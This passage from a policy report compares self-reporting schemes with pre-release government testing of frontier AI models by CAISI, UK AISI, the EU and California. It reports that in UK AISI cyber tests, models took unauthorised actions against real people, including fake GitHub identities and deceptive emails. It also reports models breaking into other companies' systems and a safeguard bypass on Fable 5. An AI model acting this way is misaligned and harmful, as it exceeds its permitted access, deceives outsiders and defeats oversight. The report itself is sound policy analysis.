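The terms of leniency also affect whether firms come forward. The American policy began in 1978 and attracted about one application a year. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel that nobody was investigating, allowed it in some cases after an investigation had begun, and extended protection to cooperating employees. Applications rose to more than one a month. Cartel fines also grew in the 1990s, so the new terms may not explain the whole increase. But Miller (2009), in *Strategic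 Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that discoveries of cartels rose after the change and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed cartels and then discouraged new ones.

The usual objection is that companies confess when a cartel is already collapsing, while stable, profitable cartels stay hidden. Leniency also doesn't stop customers from suing. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that leniency applications fell by more than half between 2015 and 2020, and lawyers often blame the growth of damages claims. American law reduces this problem. A successful applicant that helps the victims has to pay only for the harm it caused, while other cartel members may owe three times the harm.

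### The Justice Department's wider offer

In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first self-reporting policy covering all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The department will normally decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates and puts things right. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the company also avoids a penalty and an outside monitor. A company may lose this presumption against prosecution if its misconduct was pervasive or especially serious, but prosecutors can still choose not to prosecute.

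Companies that narrowly fail to qualify for full relief can get a "near-miss" settlement, with a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the normal range. The Criminal Division had previously offered a fixed 75% reduction, according to Covington (2026). The first such agreement came in October 2026, when Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $976,000 for selling networking equipment and services to a Russian weapons maker owned by a sanctioned entity. The company didn't qualify for full relief because it came forward when press coverage was imminent, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

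The department also tries to make companies and their employees compete to report misconduct first, by paying awards to whistleblowers in some kinds of cases. If an employee reports misconduct to both the company and the department, the company can still qualify by coming forward within 120 days, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

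The law firm Steptoe argues that the department leaves out the largest costs. Using data from Stanford Law School, it estimates that the average publicly disclosed investigation into foreign bribery lasts about 39 months and costs the company about $62m before any penalty. Suppose a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of being caught, and would then have to pay for the same investigation. Even with no fine for confessing, coming forward would save it money on average only if the fine for being caught exceeded about $560m. The average probably overstates the cost for smaller companies, and Steptoe sells advice to firms making this decision. But its basic point is sound, because the company still has to pay for the investigation even if the department waives the fine.

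Steptoe also points out that the chance of detection varies greatly between fields. Health care companies send the government a record of every bill, and employees who report fraud can earn a share of any money the government recovers. Bribes paid abroad are much harder to find. About 41% of the companies in Stanford's foreign bribery data had reported themselves, but the data doesn't show how often companies come forward, because it leaves out those that kept quiet and were never caught.

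A separate health care scheme, launched in October 2026, fits this argument. *DOJ, HHS launch self-disclosure pilot for health FCA violations* (Appel, 2026) reports that companies that come forward may pay less than half the usual fines for false claims. A discount of that size would attract few firms in a field where violations are rarely detected, but it might work for billing fraud.

It is still hard to tell from the numbers how many companies the March policy has persuaded to come forward. The department declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device company, soon after issuing the policy, and Bosch, a German engineering company, in June. An optometry practice became the first health care company to receive the same treatment, according to Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy*. The law firm Cahill counts 12 company settlements and other resolutions by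 the department's fraud prosecutors in 2025, but that total includes companies that had not reported themselves. The presumption against prosecution is weakest for the most serious misconduct, so companies that have committed it have the least assurance of how the department would treat them if they came forward.

### Pilots who report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

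The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, wanted pilots to report their mistakes. It asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports because, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, it doubted that pilots would confess to the body that could suspend their licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA helps pay for it, but NASA runs it and has no power to punish pilots.

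NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the person who wrote a report. They return a dated slip to that person as proof of filing and destroy the original report. The FAA and the public can then read anonymous versions of selected reports.

The slip helps the pilot if the FAA later discovers the mistake in some other way. The FAA may still record a violation, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have reported within ten days. Confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes either. NASA passes reports of these to the relevant agency with the reporting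 person's identity attached.

Pilots have unusually good reasons to report mistakes this way. A report takes about half an hour, doesn't reveal to the FAA who made the mistake, and reduces the punishment if the FAA finds out anyway.

NASA received 90,100 reports in 2014 and 106,087 in 2023, though the number fell to 65,656 in the first year of the pandemic. In a 2025 filing, the *Supporting Statement*, NASA planned for up to 126,000 aviation reports a year. About 85% of these would come through airlines, which forward reports their staff have already made at work. The system costs about $3m a year to run.

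The reports cannot be used to measure how often things go wrong. Pilots often file to get the protection from penalties, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, and filing does not protect someone who broke a rule deliberately. Many reports therefore describe small, honest mistakes. That is less of a problem here than at the EPA, because the system exists to spot hazards before they cause an accident, and a narrow escape can look minor until another crew repeats it. NASA has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could act on them.

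The system is a weaker guide to how companies behave because, as NASA points out, the reports come from individuals, who can lose their licences but don't have a product launch or a share price to protect. A newer FAA order, finalised in October 2026, applies to organisations. It generally exempts safety information given voluntarily to the US Aviation Safety Team, a government-industry group, from freedom of information requests. There are exclusions for possible crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order protects companies from publicity, but it is too recent to show whether they will share more.

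### Features that go with high participation

Comparing totals across these schemes is only suggestive, because a pilot's half-hour report and a four-year tax negotiation each count as one, and in most of the schemes nobody knows how many people or firms were eligible. The evidence is better where researchers compared facilities within one scheme, as Short and Toffel did, or where an authority changed its terms and applications rose, as with American cartel leniency. The table ranks the features roughly by the strength of the evidence that they bring people forward. It does not show whether people then report what matters most.

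| Feature | Where it appears | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm needs approval anyway | FDA advice, EU merger talks, many applications to the FCA's sandbox | Fairly strong: early contact is routine in different industries, even with waits of weeks or months |
| The authority is likely to find out anyway | EPA disclosures, British mergers, health care billing | Fairly strong for the EPA, where recent enforcement raised self-reporting; suggestive for the others |
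| Someone else may report first | Cartel leniency, whistleblower awards | Moderate for cartels; little evidence yet for the Justice Department's wider policy |
| Full relief on terms known in advance | Cartel leniency, immunity for EPA disclosures, aviation reports | Moderate: applications and disclosures were higher with it, but other causes may have contributed |
| The body receiving the report cannot punish | Aviation reports to NASA | Suggestive: volume is very high, but the reports come from individuals |
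| The answer binds the authority | Advance pricing agreements | Suggestive: some large companies wait years for one, but few apply, and ordinary tax rulings are also binding |
| A quick reply | FDA advice | Weak: the FDA is no faster than the ICO, and tax applicants accept far longer waits |

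## What have labs agreed to let governments test?

Frontier labs don't need general approval to release a model in the United States, Britain or the EU, and no law there requires them to submit one for government testing first. They therefore lack the main reason device makers go to the FDA. Several labs have still agreed to let American and British officials test models before release. The EU and California have put more of their demands into law, but these mostly concern documents.

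| Arrangement | Who decides whether a lab takes part? | What may the authority do with what it learns? | What does the lab get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The lab | Advise the lab and inform others in government | Test results, including from classified testing |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | The lab, though the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered | Mostly unknown; the order calls for limits on use and disclosure | An answer on whether its model is covered, and a say in who gets early access |
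| White House Accord | The company | Little specified; the company hires the auditor and its own board reviews compliance | Goodwill at the White House |
| UK AISI agreements | The lab | Advise the lab, inform ministers and publish some findings | Test results and help with safeguards |
| EU AI Act | The law; the European Commission chooses which models to evaluate | Demand changes, restrict or recall the model, fine the company | Continued access to the EU market |
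| California's SB 53 | The law, for companies above set thresholds | Seek penalties for breaches of the law | Nothing beyond compliance |

### CAISI's agreements with five companies

CAISI made its first testing agreements in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on measuring and reducing risks. In return, the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

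In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST also announced that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy. It didn't list the changes or name the partners, though OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious candidates. The announcement concentrates on national security, but it also mentions using the results to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", which has little to do with safety.

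Labs frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or missing safeguards. If a model refuses 99 out of 100 questions about nerve agents, a test of the public version mostly measures its refusals. Officials also need to know what the model could explain to somebody who found a way around those refusals.

Giving a government a model without safeguards is riskier than sending a regulator an impact assessment, because a thief could use the model at once, while the assessment only describes a risky product. It would be safer for the lab to let evaluators use the model on the lab's own computers than to supply a copy. NIST's announcement does not specify which arrangement applies.

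Evaluators from across government, not only CAISI, can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Officials from several agencies also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. A lab that signs with CAISI, a small civilian office, may therefore be showing its model to a much larger part of the government.

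The public learns very little about the test results. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Labs may like the privacy, but they get no public credit for good results, and outsiders can't tell whether a test was thorough.

Leadership turnover at the center could also worry a lab that is about to share its secrets. In April 2026 the center's director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST has been running the center as acting director.

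### Executive Order 14409

In its May announcement, NIST described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. Less than a month later, President Trump gave the most important decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough for special treatment. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the scheme.

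The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model before the general public. A partner might be a bank or power company that could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems.

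Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though some press reports describe them as coming before public release, which can be much later. If a lab plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

Under an earlier draft of the order, labs would have shared models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (May 2026). The final order replaced that minimum with a maximum, so a lab that offers only a week still meets its terms.

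Officials cannot use this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its powers under other laws, such as the export controls it used in June to take two Anthropic models off the market.

The order offers labs some protection for their secrets by making access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use and disclosure, though it leaves the details to the framework. It doesn't promise that officials won't act against a lab based on what they find, so it isn't a safe harbour. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a lab whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

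Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets the secret threshold. It also warns that foreign developers could face trouble at home for giving a model to an American intelligence agency. It expects a voluntary scheme with many participants to become hard to refuse, since companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The firm has an interest in making the order look complicated, but the uncertainty about the threshold follows from the order's text.

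The NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider would catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money, though another assessor would add time and cost.

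This objection matters most when the NSA underestimates a model. A lab that disagreed with a designation could decline to share the model, since taking part is voluntary. But if the NSA mistakenly placed a dangerous model below the threshold, the lab would have no reason to complain and outsiders would have no way to notice the error.

### The framework the White House kept private

The order also asked officials to design the voluntary framework for sharing models. The White House met its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then went through the framework with industry on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model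 evaluation framework* (2026).

Outsiders know the text only through people who were briefed on it. Their accounts in Axios' *Scoop* (August 2026) describe a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions, and "national security risks" could be broader than the order's threshold, which concerns only cyber capabilities.

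A "closed-source" model runs on the company's own computers, and customers use it remotely. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. This is awkward for a safety scheme, because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can correct or withdraw a closed model after release, but it can't recall copies of an open one.

Excluding open models may help some companies and harm others. Developers of open models avoid the review, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported fears that customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open models were unsure whether they could submit one.

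During the review period, the developer or the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Axios's sources also said employees would have limited access. Nolan took "employees" to mean the lab's own staff. If she is right, the review could slow a lab's own work as well as delay the release, because labs use unreleased models internally and might have to do without their best one for up to a month.

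The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes sense because a lab may keep training a model after an early test, and the results would then apply to a version it never released. But a late test leaves less time to fix problems. If officials find a serious weakness three days before launch, the lab can add a filter or postpone the launch, but it probably can't retrain the model in time. The framework therefore makes test results more accurate but loses some of the advantage of early consultation.

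Various officials will carry out the review, and no single office will be in charge. A lab's lawyers would want to know who decides and whether the company can appeal. Prior consultation has faults, but it does have one authority, published time limits and a right of appeal against a ban.

It is unclear what a lab gets for taking part. A source in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That may be a strong incentive for a large American company with government contracts, but it means little to a Chinese developer.

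The White House decided not to publish the framework, although the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them to everyone. Secrecy about the test questions is easy to defend, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do well or badly. That argument doesn't apply to confidentiality terms, time limits or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

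Critics on the left and right asked for the framework's text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects partly on competition grounds, because large companies had seen the rules and most open-source developers had not. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The lack of news about a release isn't proof, but a release would probably have attracted attention because so many people had asked for one.

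### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made a separate set of promises by signing the White House Accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The document's formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path to self-regulation. The commitment provides for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment rather than a penalty. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits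 Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review the company's compliance.

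The controls are meant to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed during the summer that models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

A company can meet the audit deadline by signing a contract, because the commitments set no date for the auditor to finish. As reported, they also don't require the auditor to test a model before release or give the findings to the government. A company could keep every promise on time and still release a model in February that no outsider had tested. The auditor could become a useful check if the company gave it early access, but the company would choose and pay the auditor.

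The Associated Press reported that, as of early November, the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises. The new dates at least give outsiders something to check, since they can ask a company in January whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is.

### What UK AISI tests

UK AISI also relies on labs to share their models voluntarily. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. These set out plans to cooperate but don't legally oblige the companies to share any models.

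The institute tests whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. It also tests whether they could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and how easily a determined user could get around their safeguards. Evaluators need a version of the model with safeguards on to see whether they can be broken, and often need one with them off to see what the model can do.

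In cyber tests in July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important cyber-safety filters. According to Nolan, the models then took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. It began building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring.

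A lab that permits such a test therefore risks not only a leak, but also that its model will harm outsiders while someone else controls it and that the institute will publish the lab's name. Private testers can cause such harm too. A contractor's mistake gave a Meta model the internet access it used to break into another company's systems. These risks give labs a reason to want clear terms on who controls the test, who pays for damage and who tells the public.

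### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Commission has much stronger legal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents aren't enough to show whether the company is obeying the law. It can also investigate a systemic risk this way, meaning a danger that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to help.

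A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act allowed these enforcement powers to begin in August 2026.

None of this requires a lab to submit a model for testing before release. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the AI Office may know about a model while the company is still training it. But the company can launch the model without waiting for officials to test it, provided it has met its other duties.

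The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they are meeting those duties. A company that signs the safety chapter must assess a model's risks and normally send the AI Office a report by the time of release, though in some circumstances it can send the full report up to 15 working days later. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Those evaluators can be private firms, so the code doesn't require testing by a government.

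The report has the same weakness as an impact assessment, because the company describes its own risks. Unlike an impact assessment, it goes to the regulator for every model the chapter covers, even if the company rates the remaining risk as low. The AI Office can compare reports from several labs and use its legal powers if a report seems to understate the risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can still release the model, as long as it discloses this.

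Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, including some unreleased systems. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

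*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and is meant to give officials enough evidence to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. Checking is harder, and the paper argues that California still needs better capacity to evaluate models. SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model before its release, so officials who doubt a company's published results must usually start from what the company has chosen to write down.

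## How often have labs shared models before release?

Neither the labs nor the institutes publish a full list of the models that governments have tested before release, so outsiders can't calculate a participation rate. In the known cases, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly shared their strongest models with UK AISI since 2024, while Google DeepMind has been less consistent. Outsiders know little about other labs. In September 2026 UK AISI lost early access to several American models, apparently because the White House wanted to check them first.

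### Promises and complaints, 2023 to 2024

At the first AI Safety Summit, in November 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and several other companies agreed with a group of governments that officials should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and did not settle practical matters such as how long a test could take.

The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that the companies wanted to know which tests UK AISI would run, how long they would last and what would happen if it found a risk. Two months later, Politico reported that most of the leading labs had still not given the institute early access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

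That June, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to UK AISI before launch. After the American institute signed its first agreements in August, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. They published reports on both after launch. In one part of the o1 test, American evaluators gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45% of them, while the best earlier model they compared it with solved 35%. The institutes warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

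### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Sixteen companies, including Google, made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before deploying them, to consider the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate", and to explain publicly how governments and other outsiders were involved. They did not promise to give any institute a particular model.

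Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first short safety document about three weeks later. In August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that UK AISI was among the bodies that checked Gemini 2.5. But TIME reported that the institute received the model only after the March release.

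Part of the dispute was about when a model counts as released. Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, but Google didn't drop the experimental label until June. The institute got the model between those dates, so it had access before release only if the June date counts. Any participation rate would depend on choices like this, and a lab can influence the rate by what it calls a launch.

Google did say that it gave UK AISI early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that November.

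### The record, lab by lab

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that UK AISI had been trying since May to break its safeguards against biological misuse, including those on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August. This is one of the few cases where the public knows roughly how long the testers had.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request.

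Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic said officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Testing with the government before release did not protect the company from these controls.

For other 2026 releases, often only the date is public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, is dated 30 June, and its card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives 9 November as the release date of Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

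Most of the evidence on September's releases comes from the press. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* both include statements from the British government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers three models released later that month.

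In the table, "unknown" means a gap in the public record and does not imply that the lab refused.

| Model | Released | Institute | Tested before release? | Time allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | UK AISI | Yes | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | UK and US institutes | Yes | Unknown | The institutes' joint report |
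| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | UK AISI | Tested in April; unclear whether before launch | Unknown | The Next Web |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | UK AISI and US government | Yes | Unknown | Quartz, citing Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic (date only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic (date only) |
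| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, to selected partners | UK AISI | No | None | The Next Web, citing the Financial Times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | UK AISI | Reportedly not | None reported | Kelly, citing Politico |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Epoch AI (date only) |
| **Google DeepMind** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as "experimental" | UK AISI | No, only afterwards | None | TIME |
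| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | UK AISI | Yes | Unknown | Google |
| Gemini models of 2026 | Various | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| o1 | December 2024 | UK and US institutes | Yes | Unknown | The institutes' joint report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | UK AISI | Yes, at least its safeguards | Work on safeguards began in May | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early September 2026 | UK AISI | Yes | Unknown | ITPro, quoting the Cabinet Office |
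| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | UK AISI | Reportedly not | None reported | Kelly, citing Politico |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None |

In seven of the eleven rows with a clear answer (64%), the lab shared the model before release. This figure is a very poor guide to how often labs share models, because labs like to announce that a government has tested their model and journalists like to report refusals, but an uneventful release without a test gets neither an announcement nor a news story. The table also leaves out many smaller models.

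### Why 40 evaluations is not a participation rate

CAISI's own total doesn't show how often labs shared models before release either. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but if it tests successive versions of a model, one model could account for several of them. UK AISI, for instance, tested Claude Mythos Preview in April and a newer version in May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

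Some of CAISI's evaluations also needed no cooperation from the developer. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI has not said how many models it asked to test, or how many the labs released in the same period.

CAISI's total of 40 evaluations is consistent with a participation rate of either 40% or 100%. Suppose ten of the evaluations covered models already in public use and the other 30 covered unreleased models. If those 30 covered three versions each of ten models, and the labs released 25 frontier models in that time, the participation rate would be 40%. If each of the 30 covered a different model, and the labs released only those 30 models, the rate would be 100%.

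### The case of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have identical weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5.1 will do more of the sensitive biology and cybersecurity work that Fable 5.1 refuses, so Anthropic limited it to vetted users.

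About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before launch, although it had given comparable American organisations access. According to The Next Web, the newspaper called this the first time a lab had kept a major model from the institute before release. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the models that labs withheld in early 2024 were earlier cases. ITPro made the narrower claim that Anthropic had never left the institute out before.

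Officials could still buy access to Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but its safeguards would have hidden much of what they wanted to measure. A test after launch also comes too late to change what the public first receives.

Anthropic only partly explained why the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could not test Mythos 5.1. Its announcement said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to expand access, as quoted in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations.

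The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI was still working with the company, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American labs. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also had no access to Mythos 5.1. It had begun testing the older Mythos 5 that week, after months of talks.

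#### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official said the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

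The request formally affected only the order of testing, but it could easily keep the British institute from testing a model before launch. If a lab finishes a model three weeks before launch and the Americans need all three weeks, no time is left for anyone else. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly reports that the request covered these models, though neither company confirmed that it had complied.

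The official's claim of a long-standing policy is hard to check. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only a few weeks earlier. That fits the policy if American officials had already finished with the model, but nobody has said whether they had. The date of the White House's first request isn't public either, so the request may have come before or after Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

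#### The reversal

The Trump administration dropped the request within weeks. The Straits Times reported this on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing The Telegraph. The same day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for the US reversal.

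Narayan was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but he didn't promise that this would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Opus 5.5 was reportedly handled the same way three weeks later, so by that test Mythos 5.1 was not an exception. The first major releases after the reversal, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, would be a better test of whether access has returned, but it is unknown whether UK AISI received either of them early.

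British observers disagreed about what the episode meant. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought it "unserious" for Britain to build a strategy on UK AISI beyond the next two years. The October reversal is some evidence against his view, but it also showed that UK AISI's access depended on a decision in Washington.

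### Who is missing?

The most obvious absence is Meta, which joined the 2023 summit agreement but is not among the five companies with CAISI agreements or the three that signed memoranda with the British government. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, told Politico in 2024 that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Microsoft and xAI have had CAISI agreements since May 2026, but there is no public record of which of their models, if any, CAISI has tested.

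Chinese labs are missing too, at least from the British and American records. China requires companies to register many public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch. That process is compulsory and focuses heavily on what a chatbot may say, so it is not closely comparable to voluntary testing of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons.

An institute can test an open model the day it comes out without asking the developer, as CAISI could with DeepSeek's models. An evaluation of an open model therefore doesn't show whether the developer was willing to share it before release.

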